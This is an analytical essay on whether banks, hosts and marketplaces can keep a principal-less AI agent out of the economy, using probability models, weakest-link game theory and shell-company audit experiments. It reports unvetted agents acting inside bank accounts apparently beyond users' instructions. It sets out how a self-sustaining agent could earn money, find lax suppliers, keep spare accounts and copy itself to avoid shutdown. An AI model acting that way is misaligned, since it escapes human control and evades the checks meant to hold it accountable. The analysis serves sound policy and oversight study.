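# Is one permissive counterparty enough? Gatekeeping of AI agents and the problem of incomplete coverage

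## What is the argument that one permissive counterparty is enough?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, renting or selling, with little human direction. To do these things in the ordinary economy, it must deal with firms, such as a bank or payment processor to hold and move its money, a hosting company to supply it with computers, and perhaps a marketplace where buyers can find it. Each of these firms is a counterparty, meaning the other side of a transaction. A counterparty is a gatekeeper if its refusal can keep a customer out of an activity. The argument that one permissive counterparty is enough is that an agent would need only one willing firm in each line of business. It is an objection to the view of some people who expect gatekeepers to limit what an agent could do once no human controlled it, because it would still need firms to accept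 it as a customer.

Suppose an agent has no principal, meaning no person or firm that it acts for and that answers for it in law. It wants to rent a server, receive money and sell a service such as document translation. There are ten hosts, ten payment firms and ten marketplaces, and in each group nine refuse any customer who cannot show who stands behind it. Coverage, the share of gatekeepers of one kind that apply a rule in practice, is therefore 90%, which is high by most standards. But the agent needs only one firm of each kind. It tries the hosts until one accepts, then does the same with the payment firms and the marketplaces. It ends up with a server, an account and a shop, and the twenty-seven firms that refuse such customers have only made its search longer.

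### The premises

Set out explicitly, the argument runs as follows:

1. To act in the economy, the agent needs at least one counterparty of each necessary kind.
2. Within a kind, any one counterparty will do.
3. In every kind, some counterparty will always accept the agent.
4. Therefore, gatekeeping that covers only some of the counterparties fails to keep the agent out.

The argument looks valid, and most of the dispute is over whether its premises are true. But "always" in premise 3 is ambiguous. It could mean that one particular firm accepts the agent at every moment, or only that at every moment some firm does, though perhaps a different one each month. The second claim is weaker and much easier to believe, and it is enough to get the agent in, but it doesn't show that the agent can afford to stay. Each time a firm closes the account, the agent incurs a switching cost, which is the money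 and time lost in replacing a supplier. So the conclusion needs a further assumption, usually unstated, that the agent can find a permissive firm, and replace it when necessary, for less than the agent earns. How long the search takes is a matter of probability.

Premise 1 can also be used against the argument. If all the suppliers of one necessary service form a tier, the agent needs an acceptance in every tier, so a complete refusal in one tier stops it, however lax the others are. A defender of the argument must therefore show that premise 3 holds in every tier, and a single exception is enough to defeat it. The natural place to look for an exception is a chokepoint, which is a tier (or a firm above a tier) with so few substitutes that its refusal ends the activity.

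Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. For premise 3, there are experiments in which researchers pose as dubious customers and count how often they are accepted, and histories of web hosts and marketplaces that took in customers others had expelled. Offshore finance tests whether governments can make premise 3 false by closing the gaps over time. Correspondent banking and card payments bear mainly on premise 2, because a permissive bank is a poor substitute for a strict one if it cannot reach the rest of the financial system. Sanctions bear on both premises, since they show where refused payments went and what it cost to reroute them.

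Premise 1 is the only one for which AI agents themselves provide evidence, and it is less secure than it looks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, calls it a misconception that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous. Anyone can open a wallet without a bank, and the agent can use it to trade and pay without a human approving each step. But whoever administers the agent's servers can still switch them off. A wallet therefore removes the bank as a necessary counterparty, at least for dealings in cryptocurrency, but the agent still needs a host.

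An agent may also use somebody else's account. *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that major US banks were detecting unauthorised third-party agents inside customer accounts. Some of these agents attempted actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) presents the discovery as a threat to online banking security. The discovery is also a problem for the theory of gatekeeping, because the agents got into accounts without any bank having to accept them as customers. The evidence is thin, though. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and an agent that a bank has not vetted may still have an owner.

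Not every firm that welcomes agents is permissive in the relevant sense. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that lets agents move money under set permissions. The account is for merchants, who are principals that a bank can check in the usual way.

### Capability, power and institutions

The argument belongs to a wider dispute about what very capable AI systems could do in the world. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI's impact depends on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that it is a mistake to infer a system's influence from its intelligence. Power depends both on capability, which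 is what a system can do with the means at its disposal, and on which means other people let it have. For example, a program that drafts excellent contracts has no power over anyone's property until somebody signs one.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* uses "power" a little differently, to mean roughly whatever helps many sorts of agents pursue many sorts of goals, such as money. An agent with a lot of money is already powerful in this sense, whereas under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition it becomes powerful when it spends the money. Gatekeepers matter under both definitions, because an agent can't change anything with money that no host will accept.

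The essay gives institutions several roles. Regulators slow the spread of AI in consequential work, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. Organisations that use AI audit systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards, so that control stays "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and makes up a growing share of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse at the receiving end. Their example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages are used to extract passwords or money, and where filters on incoming mail and browser warnings do more good than restrictions on writing emails. A bank that turns away a customer it cannot identify is a similar defence. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which says that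 many of the limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that banks and hosts would stop an agent that nobody controls. The control they describe belongs largely to the organisation that deploys a system, and an agent without a principal has no such organisation. Their thesis also leaves open how many outside parties must refuse an agent. A rule that nine firms in ten follow is external to the agent, but whether it limits the agent is the question in dispute. The guide also lists the reform of "sclerotic institutions" among the uncertain prerequisites for adopting AI, which is awkward because much the same institutions would have to learn to recognise agents and refuse them.

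The best-known opponents of this view are the members of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two camps, the project's members expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual improvement that came with earlier technologies. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a point that comes close to premise 3. Narayanan and Kapoor infer slow adoption from the caution of bodies such as hospitals and courts, but the essay argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most conservative. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by a hospital. But it adds that even the most aggressive hospital "is still a hospital, and probably pretty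 careful". Similarly, where every gatekeeper in a tier needs a licence and bears liability, the laxest may still be fairly strict, so premise 3 needs separate evidence for each tier.

The AI Futures Project's second objection is that outside controls will work while AI stays near the human level but fail against something far more capable, much as a good password fails against a determined intelligence service. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether safety measures can suffice for highly capable systems. The objection concerns an agent clever enough to defeat a careful gatekeeper. The argument about permissive counterparties doesn't require such an agent, because one of modest ability can get past a careless gatekeeper if it keeps asking.

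For a direct statement that AI systems could obtain money and computing power for themselves, the most useful source is *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). It describes an agent that sells services, takes payment into a wallet under its own control, and spends the proceeds on computing, storage, transaction fees and inference (the running of the language model on which it depends). It keeps a reserve against bad months. It can persist if

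$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

that is, if its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. With a surplus it can rent further machines and start copies of itself, after which the loss of one copy no longer ends the line. Both the earning and the copying depend on suppliers. Such agents have no identity as natural persons and would face serious difficulty with traditional banks, so they would rely on providers of models and cloud computing that take cryptocurrency.

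This restates premises 1 and 3, but the inequality also shows how partial gatekeeping might work without excluding anybody. Refusals by the large marketplaces reduce the agent's revenue, and a permissive host that charges extra for the risk raises its costs. If the two effects together leave revenue below cost, the agent fails even though some firm in every tier was willing to serve it.

AI systems still fall short of this partly because they lack skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) said they still had trouble passing identity checks, setting up deployments that last, and getting past realistic security. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks about two hours and seventeen minutes long, while the estimated requirement was weeks. Better skills help less with identity checks than with deployments and security, because an agent that forges a better passport still has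 no legal person behind it.

### Checks, intermediaries and sanctions

Know-your-customer rules require a business by law to establish who a customer is before serving them. Banks in all major countries must follow such rules, but web hosts in most countries have had no comparable duty. For an individual, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and documents to prove them. For a company, it must also identify the people who ultimately own or control it, often everyone who holds at least a quarter of the shares. Once the account is open, the bank must monitor it and report suspicious activity to the authorities.

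A shell company has no staff, premises or trade of its own. Such companies are legal and have ordinary uses, such as holding a building or a patent. They matter here because a company can be a customer. Whoever forms one gets a name, a registration number and a certificate to show a bank. If the bank checks nothing else, it has established only that the certificate is genuine.

Banks are also customers of other banks. Suppose a firm in Nairobi owes dollars to a supplier in Texas. The firm's bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, its correspondent bank. The Nairobi bank takes the money from the firm and sends an instruction to the New York bank. The New York bank then debits the Nairobi bank's account and passes the dollars to the supplier's bank. The New York bank does not deal with the firm directly and relies heavily on checks made in Nairobi, so a lax bank can pass its customers'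 payments through strict banks. A strict correspondent can also close a lax bank's account, which cuts off a route to dollars for all of the lax bank's customers.

A card payment has a similar structure. The buyer's card comes from an issuing bank. The merchant has a contract with an acquiring bank, which connects it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, often through a payment processor that handles the technical side. When the buyer pays, the request goes from the merchant to the acquiring bank, through the network, to the issuing bank, which approves or declines it. The money then follows the same route in reverse, minus fees. If the merchant vanishes without delivering, buyers reclaim their money through their own banks and the acquiring bank bears the loss, so it has good reason to care who its merchants are. A rejected merchant can try many other acquiring banks, but they all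 depend on a handful of networks.

Sanctions are government bans or restrictions on dealing with particular people, firms or countries. Primary sanctions apply to the imposing government's citizens and companies, and to anyone whose transaction passes through its territory, as most large dollar payments pass through the United States. A trader elsewhere who avoids that territory can usually ignore them. Secondary sanctions penalize firms in third countries for dealing with the target, for instance by cutting off a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in New York. They give a government some leverage over a permissive counterparty that its ordinary laws do not reach.

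### Deliberate, negligent and lawful permissiveness

A permissive counterparty is a gatekeeper that accepts customers most others refuse. Its reasons for accepting them don't matter to premise 3, but the best way to try to make that premise false depends on them.

Some firms are permissive on purpose. A host may advertise that it ignores complaints and charge more for it, and a payment firm may know exactly what its customer sells. Guidance and training won't change such firms. They may respond only to prosecution, the loss of a licence, or a refusal of service by the companies they depend on, such as a correspondent bank or the network that connects their servers to the internet.

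Negligence is a different problem because the bank has the rule in its manual and more or less believes it follows it. But a clerk doesn't ask for the owner's name, or the software accepts a forged document. Coverage is then lower in practice than on paper, and nobody knows by how much until somebody tests it. The threat of prison does little to a manager who doesn't know the checks are failing. A supervisor can instead submit false applications to see which ones succeed, then fine the bank or make it pay for better checks.

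Other firms can accept the customer legally because their country doesn't require them to identify customers or exempts their line of business. A test would find no violation for a local supervisor to fine. The remedy has to be a change in the law, perhaps under a treaty or diplomatic pressure, or action from abroad through secondary sanctions and foreign partners' refusal to deal with these firms. A public blockchain is an extreme case because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, it can ensure that agents' and humans' transactions are treated equally.

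Some firms fit more than one description. A bank may set up in a lenient country so that it can do openly what would be a crime at home, which makes its permissiveness both deliberate and lawful. The remedies also affect one another through displacement, the movement of refused business to another supplier or country. If a government fines its negligent banks until they become careful, some of the customers they now refuse will go to banks that are lax on purpose, or to banks abroad that have no duty to ask. Premise 3 may still hold in full after that. But the remaining permissive firms are fewer and can charge more, and an agent that lives on its own earnings has to pay their prices.

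## How much refusal does it take to stop a customer who keeps asking?

Some kinds of protection are only as good as their worst part. With most public goods, such as a fund for a park, contributions add up, so a generous donor can make up for a mean one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other goods follow a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the minimum that anyone provides. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, retell his illustration, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land, and the whole island floods if the weakest dike breaks. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the same paper, wrote the rule as

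$$X = \min_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is what person $i$ contributes and $X$ is the protection that everybody gets. If $x_i$ is instead the strictness of bank $i$, and a refused customer can go to any bank, the public gets the protection of the laxest one.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several people. He uses city walls to illustrate three cases. In the total-effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and the defence is as good as its lowest point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. Banks that compete for the same customers are like stretches of one wall, so they fall under the weakest-link rule. A bank and a web host are more like separate walls if the customer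 needs to get past both.

Suppose party $i$ gains $v_i$ if the system holds and pays $c_i$ for each unit of its effort $x_i$. Its expected payoff is $P(X)v_i - c_i x_i$, where $P(X)$ is the probability that the system holds. Each party adds effort until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that party. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost stops first, and the others stop at the same level because any further effort would cost them money and add no protection. Varian also finds that where costs differ, such systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs.

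### Free riding in the laboratory

Under the weakest-link rule, people can't leave the work to others, because no one else's effort can replace their own. Hirshleifer therefore expected the shortfall to be much smaller under this rule than when contributions add up, and larger under the best-shot rule than when they add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments. When subjects chose in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, and subjects did little free riding under the weakest-link rule. When they submitted sealed bids at the same time, they only partly reached the ideal outcome.

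These were two-player games, as Cartwright and colleagues note. Groups of three also do fairly well, but in larger groups contributions usually fall fast to the minimum. The best-known demonstration is a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, review. Between 14 and 16 players each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and each received

$$u = 0.6 + 0.2m - 0.1k,$$

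where $k$ is the player's own choice and $m$ the lowest choice in the group. If everyone chooses 7, everyone gets 1.30. If everyone chooses 1, everyone gets 0.70, but a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets only 0.10. Within ten rounds the groups slid to the worst of these outcomes in which all choose alike. Pairs who kept the same partner managed to settle on the best.

All the players in such a group want the high outcome, but they choose low numbers for fear that somebody else will. Information and communication help a good deal. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) gave groups of ten people 20 tokens each and charged every member €15 unless each contributed at least a threshold amount. When members knew that the threshold was 15 tokens, 90% of groups reached it if they had exchanged non-binding pledges, and 30% if they had not. When members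 could pledge but knew only that the threshold was between 10 and 20, the average chance of success was 15%, although average contributions barely changed. The failures came largely from a small minority who gave little or nothing, which the others could not make up for.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, because experimenters can usually prevent it by making success more valuable, effort cheaper or communication easier. This would support a precise published standard for banks' customer checks.

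But in all these games the careless player shares the loss. A permissive bank earns fees by being lax, and the harm its customers do may fall on people unconnected to it. In the formula above, such a bank's payoff lacks the term $0.2m$, leaving $0.6 - 0.1k$, which is highest at $k = 1$ whatever the others do. Pledges and precise standards don't change its choice, because it isn't trying to coordinate. One such bank among ten is enough to keep $m$ at 1.

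Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and a party pays for the harm only if it fell short. He finds that this produces the right amount of effort, whereas strict liability, under which a party pays however careful it has been, does not generally do so. Know-your-customer rules resemble a negligence rule, with a regulator in place of the court. They give the lax bank a reason to take care, provided that the regulator can detect the laxity and has authority over the bank.

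### The odds of a single acceptance

The weakest-link rule assumes that the attacker finds the weakest point at once. Hirshleifer allowed for intermediate cases, in which the lowest contribution matters most but the others also matter. Gatekeeping is one of these cases if the customer has to search, because each strict bank it tries first delays it.

Let $p$ be the acceptance rate, the probability that one approach to one gatekeeper succeeds. Assume for now that it is the same everywhere and that each firm decides independently. The customer fails once with probability $1-p$ and fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. So the chance of at least one acceptance in $n$ approaches is

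$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The customer always makes one approach, and with probability $1-p$ it is refused and faces the same situation again. The expected number of approaches, $E$, therefore satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$.

If $p = 0.087$, a figure from the experiments with dubious customers described in the next section, gatekeepers refuse more than nine approaches in ten. Yet the customer has a 60% chance of getting in after 10 approaches, 90% after 25 and 99% after 50. On average, it needs between 11 and 12 approaches. The table gives the chance of at least one acceptance for this refusal rate and some higher ones.

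| Share of approaches refused | 10 approaches | 100 approaches | 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.3% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.995% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The customer's chance of success over 1,000 approaches stays under 5% only if the refusal rate $1-p$ satisfies $(1-p)^{1000} > 0.95$. The refusal rate must therefore be at least about 99.995%, which allows one mistake in every 19,500 approaches. Few tiers contain a thousand firms, but a customer may be able to return to the same firm with different documents and meet a different clerk.

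A customer who keeps asking can get through even when no firm is lax on purpose. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any one member can launch an initiative that affects everybody. They show that if each member acts on their own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, even when all of them care only about the common good. Similarly, a tier of conscientious banks will wrongly admit a customer if there are enough banks to try, even when nearly all of them judge the customer correctly.

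The formula assumes that each acceptance is an independent chance event, but some firms are consistently lax or strict. If one of ten hosts accepts everybody and the other nine accept nobody, a customer who tries each in turn is certain to succeed by the tenth attempt, and succeeds after 5.5 attempts on average. If each host instead had an independent 10% chance of accepting, the customer would have only a 65% chance of success within ten attempts. If no firm in the tier ever accepts such a customer, persistence achieves nothing. The average acceptance rate is therefore not quite enough to predict whether a persistent customer will succeed, because it also matters whether the acceptances come from the same few firms.

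### Several services at once

An agent that needs a host, a marketplace and a payment firm has to succeed in each tier. If the tiers decide independently, the chances multiply:

$$P = \prod_t \left[1-(1-p_t)^{n_t}\right],$$

where $p_t$ is the acceptance rate in tier $t$ and $n_t$ the number of approaches that the customer can make there. Suppose that half of all approaches to hosts succeed and there are 20 hosts. Success is then nearly certain. With 50 marketplaces and an acceptance rate of 10%, it is 99.5% likely. But there are only 20 payment firms and each accepts with a probability of 1%, so the chance of finding one is 18%. The chance of obtaining all three services is also about 18%.

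Nearly all the protection here comes from the payment firms. If the hosts became far stricter and accepted only one approach in ten, the overall chance would fall only to 16%. If the payment firms halved their acceptance rate instead, the overall chance would fall to about 9.5%. Closing half of the payment firms would have almost the same effect, because when $p$ is small the result depends almost entirely on $np$. With 200 payment firms instead of 20, the customer's chance of finding one that accepts would be 87%.

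In Varian's terms, firms within a tier are a weakest-link problem, while the tiers together come close to a best-shot problem, in which protection depends mostly on the strictest tier. This helps the defenders, who need only one strict tier, but Hirshleifer expected the most free riding in best-shot problems. In Varian's version, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others make none. Hosts and marketplaces may reasonably conclude that the banks are handling the problem. If the customer then finds a way to do without a bank, for instance by trading only in cryptocurrency, it faces only firms that have not strengthened their own defenses.

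Multiplying the probabilities can also give too low a figure, because success in one tier may raise the odds of success in another. For example, a customer with a working website and some sales may look respectable to a payment firm.

### When refusals go together

A persistent customer benefits greatly when firms decide independently, because each new firm offers a new chance. If all firms consult the same source, the first refusal may predict the rest. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, works this out for borrowers who go from bank to bank. If each of 20 banks judges good and bad borrowers correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, a bad borrower who tries them all gets a loan with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, and a good one is almost certain to get one. Shaffer calculates that a single filter shared by all the banks would produce the same rate of loan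 losses if it were about 53% accurate, slightly better than a coin toss.

The results match only in the share of lent money that the banks lose. The shared filter lets through 47% of the bad borrowers instead of 88%, partly by turning away nearly half of the good ones, who can't go anywhere else. A shared filter that is 90% accurate is more attractive for gatekeeping. It admits a bad customer 10% of the time, whether there are 20 banks or 2,000, but it also excludes one honest customer in ten from the whole tier.

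Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured correlated refusals in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics to screen applicants by their performance in online games. On average, the vendor's models advised against 41.8% of applications. If the decisions were independent at that rate, about one person in 6,000 would fail all of ten applications, but 4% of those who applied for ten positions did. This comparison is crude because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also find more total rejection than chance would produce. An applicant would have to make 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms,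 assuming independent decisions predicted the rate of total rejection very accurately.

So the common vendor made the search two and a half times as long, but not hopeless. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated everyone applying for every position, each applicant passed at least one model. One vendor had built all the models but trained them separately for its clients.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared screening excludes more people. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed and every job is filled, the same number of people end up without work whether firms use one algorithm or many. They concede that varied screening lets in more people if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, but they consider this unrealistic for jobs. The assumption is reasonable for a bank, which does not run out of accounts and will normally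 open one for any customer who passes its checks. The paper's defence of shared algorithms therefore doesn't apply to gatekeeping, where a common screen can reduce the number admitted.

A shared blacklist works a little differently, because it takes effect only after somebody has reported the customer. Let $r$ be the probability that a refusal leads to a report, and suppose that every other firm then refuses. The search becomes a race between the first acceptance and the first report, and with unlimited approaches the customer wins it with probability

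$$\frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.087$, a customer with unlimited approaches was certain to get in eventually. The customer's chance drops to 49% if one refusal in ten leads to a report, and to 16% if half do. Reporting therefore reduces the chance much more than most banks could by being a little stricter on their own, but only if the customer can't return under another name. The formula also doesn't account for a permissive firm that ignores the list.

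### Finding the lax firm, and paying for the search

Customers don't search at random for long. Shaffer expects that even where banks share a scoring system, borrowers will learn which banks accept lower scores and go to them directly. The least selective banks then charge the highest interest to cover their losses. A permissive firm can shorten the search by advertising. If a customer knows which firm to ask, the expected number of approaches falls from 11 or 12 to about one, and the strictness of the other firms affects only the price.

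Refused customers can also try new firms. Shaffer reasons that a new bank faces a backlog of people whom every existing bank has refused. Using US data for 1986–1995, he found that banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at roughly twice the rate of mature banks. Inexperience could also explain this, but Shaffer thinks that unlikely because regulators require new banks to have experienced staff in key positions. *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets* (Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner, 2026) reports that the finance chief of one new bank told Shaffer that "every deadbeat in town lines up" when a bank opens.

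There is indirect evidence that refused borrowers shop around. Shaffer found that among nearly 3,000 established US banks in 1990, loan losses were higher in cities with more banks. The effect was significant for commercial loans but not for consumer loans, possibly, he suggests, because consumer lenders share credit bureaus. Beyhaghi and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data on corporate loans above $1 million, for which no common credit score exists. They found that in counties with more banks, riskier firms obtained loans and total lending was higher. In McCombs School of Business' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, Fracassi advises a business that all the other banks have rejected to go where there are many banks.

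Neither dataset follows a refused firm from one bank to the next. Places with many banks also differ in other ways, so Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at a 2016 rule that made lending more expensive for the largest banks. Where those banks had been prominent, the number of banks and the riskiness of borrowers both fell, as the theory predicts. The problem may be worse for gatekeeping than for lending, because a bank loses its own money on a bad borrower but may lose nothing on a customer who should not have an account.

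Searching costs something, however. Shaffer's borrowers stop applying when the expected benefit of another application falls below its cost, and they may become discouraged as the refusals mount. If an approach costs $k$ and an acceptance is worth $B$, another approach pays only if

$$pB > k.$$

Suppose an account is worth $2,000 to a customer and each approach costs $40 in fees, documents and time. At $p = 0.087$ the expected cost of the search is $460, well below the account's value. Below $p = 0.02$ the expected cost exceeds $2,000 and the customer should give up. A refusal rate a little above 98% is therefore enough, and the 99.995% in the earlier calculation is stricter than necessary, because no sensible customer would make a thousand approaches at $40 each. But if an approach costs 40 cents, the search is worthwhile until refusals reach 99.98%. The refusal rate needed therefore depends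 as much on the cost of asking as on the quality of the checks, and a gatekeeper can raise that cost by charging an application fee or requiring customers to appear in person.

Varian reaches a similar result for a defender and an attacker whose efforts offset each other. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to try as hard as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. The model has a single defender, so it doesn't cover a lax bank among strict ones, but it does show that lowering the attacker's costs, as cheaper approaches would, can turn an attack that wasn't worth making into a permanent one.

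### Staying in

A customer that gets an account may lose it again. If an account lasts $L$ days on average and a replacement takes $R$ days to find, the share of time during which the customer has one is

$$\frac{L}{L+R}.$$

If an account lasts 30 days and takes 15 to replace, the customer has service two thirds of the time. If its costs continue during the gaps, it must earn an average of one and a half times its daily costs on the days it has service to break even. *Self-Sovereign Agent* requires expected revenue to cover operating costs, and this calculation adds interruptions to that condition. An agent with thin margins would fail it even if it always found another bank eventually.

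At an acceptance rate of $p = 0.087$, a replacement time of 15 days means about 1.3 days per approach. If the rate fell to a tenth of that, replacement would take 150 days and the customer would have an account one sixth of the time. Gatekeepers can also shorten $L$. If better monitoring closed accounts after five days instead of 30, and replacement still took 15 days, the customer would have service a quarter of the time. A customer that needs both a bank and a host, each lasting 30 days and taking 15 to replace, has both at once only four ninths of the time if the interruptions are unrelated.

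A well-organised customer will keep a spare account. If two accounts fail independently and each is available two thirds of the time, at least one is available eight ninths of the time. The spare costs money and gives the banks a second chance to notice something suspicious, and a blacklist would tend to close both accounts together. Still, limiting uptime is a weak barrier on its own against a customer who can afford a second account.

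### What an investigator would have to measure

The values in these formulas have to be measured. Measuring acceptance rates requires tests with customers that firms should refuse under the rules, and the tests should record which firms accept as well as how many. The number of suppliers should include only those that will consider this sort of customer in the place and currency where it does business, which may be far fewer than those with a licence. Switching costs include any money that a closure freezes. The 30 and 15 days above are invented, but some actual costs are available from the history of blocked card payments.

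The remaining quantity is dependence on firms higher up. Suppose that every payment firm in a tier relies on one network, which can identify the final customer and decides once whether to allow it. If the network allows such customers with probability $q$, the chance of obtaining a payment service that works is

$$q\left[1-(1-p)^n\right],$$

which can never exceed $q$. If the network refuses 95% of such customers, their chance stays at or below 5% over a thousand approaches, even if the payment firms below it go on accepting 8.7% of the time. To get the same result by themselves, those firms would need the refusal rate of 99.995%.

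## How often do banks and company agents accept customers they should refuse?

The 8.7% acceptance rate in the calculations above comes from an experiment on company agents, firms that register companies for clients. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers, asked thousands of these firms for a shell company, and counted how many would supply one without identifying the customer. They later approached banks in a similar way. Their experiments come closest to directly measuring the acceptance rate.

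The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, says that authorities must be able to trace every company to its beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Global Shell Games* that this duty falls on company agents in practice, because most company registers simply file what they receive, and the police cannot obtain an owner's name if nobody recorded it.

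### Buying a company by email

For the first round, between about 2010 and 2012, the researchers invented 21 consultants and gave each the most common male name in his supposed home country. They found 3,773 firms through internet searches and generally approached each one twice, at least three months apart. Each consultant said he wanted to form a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, which are common reasons for forming one. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers wrote again if a firm had not replied after about a week, and they repeated the question about documents if a reply ignored it.

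*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of this round and of a second one in 2020–21, sorted into five groups.

| Outcome | What the firm did | 2010–12 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Never replied | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | Declined the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Compliant | Asked for a certified copy of the owner's photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
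| Partially compliant | Asked for a copy but did not require certification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | Offered a company without any identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 4,365 of the 7,146 emails received no reply. Another 616 brought an offer to set up a company with no identification required, which is 22% of the 2,781 replies. (The published rate per email is 8.7%, although these counts give 8.6%.) Including those from partially compliant firms, 48% of the replies fell short of the international standard. The experiment treats having to send an uncertified passport copy as an obstacle, but it may do little to stop a customer who has a scan of somebody else's passport. For that customer, nearly 19% of all emails would have led to an offer.

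Findley and colleagues convert the rate into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without requiring identification. This is the $1/p$ of the previous section, with every other outcome, including silence, counted as a refusal. The count was about 11 overall, about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. This order was surprising because the rich countries had founded the FATF and the offshore centres had a reputation for laxity.

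The American acceptance rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per email or per reply. Firms in the United States ignored 78% of the 2,996 emails, probably because many of them serve only domestic customers. But 274 of their 660 replies, or more than 40%, offered an anonymous company. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, which are especially likely to sell companies to foreigners, were particularly careless. The American acceptance rate per email was 9.1%, barely above the world average, but the rate per reply was nearly twice the average. The rate per reply matters more to a customer who can send hundreds of emails and spends time only on the firms that answer. On average, such a customer would need replies from two or three firms in the United States to get an offer, compared with four or five worldwide.

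FATF standards also call for a risk-based approach, in which riskier customers face closer scrutiny. The first round found little sign of this. Customers with apparent links to terrorism received fewer replies and fewer offers of anonymous companies, but one firm offered to form such a customer's company anonymously for an extra $25. Consultants who came from corrupt countries and said they worked in government procurement also received fewer replies, but the firms that did reply were less likely to demand certified documents from them than from harmless customers. Telling firms about the rules, or about the penalties for breaking them, made them no more likely to comply. When customers offered to pay extra for a breach of the rules, demands for certified identification fell sharply. A customer with money to spare can therefore expect to avoid these demands more often than the average customer.

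### After a decade of stricter rules

Between the two rounds, many governments tightened their laws on company ownership, and Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of beneficial owners. In 2020–21 the researchers sent about 5,400 emails asking to buy companies, and 10% led to an offer of an anonymous one. The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from about 11 to 10, so anonymous companies had become slightly easier to buy.

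Findley and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the change. The second sample came from a more thorough search, which may have added firms that never deal with foreigners. The industry had also changed, and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, for example, had gone out of business. They conclude only that it is hard to argue that the rules had become more effective. The figures for the customer with a scanned passport were almost identical in the two rounds, at 18.9% and 19.1%.

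The experiment may also have missed some of what governments did, because it tests whether firms ask for documents and the new registers don't require any. But a register provides little check if it accepts whatever owners report, as the British one did when it listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

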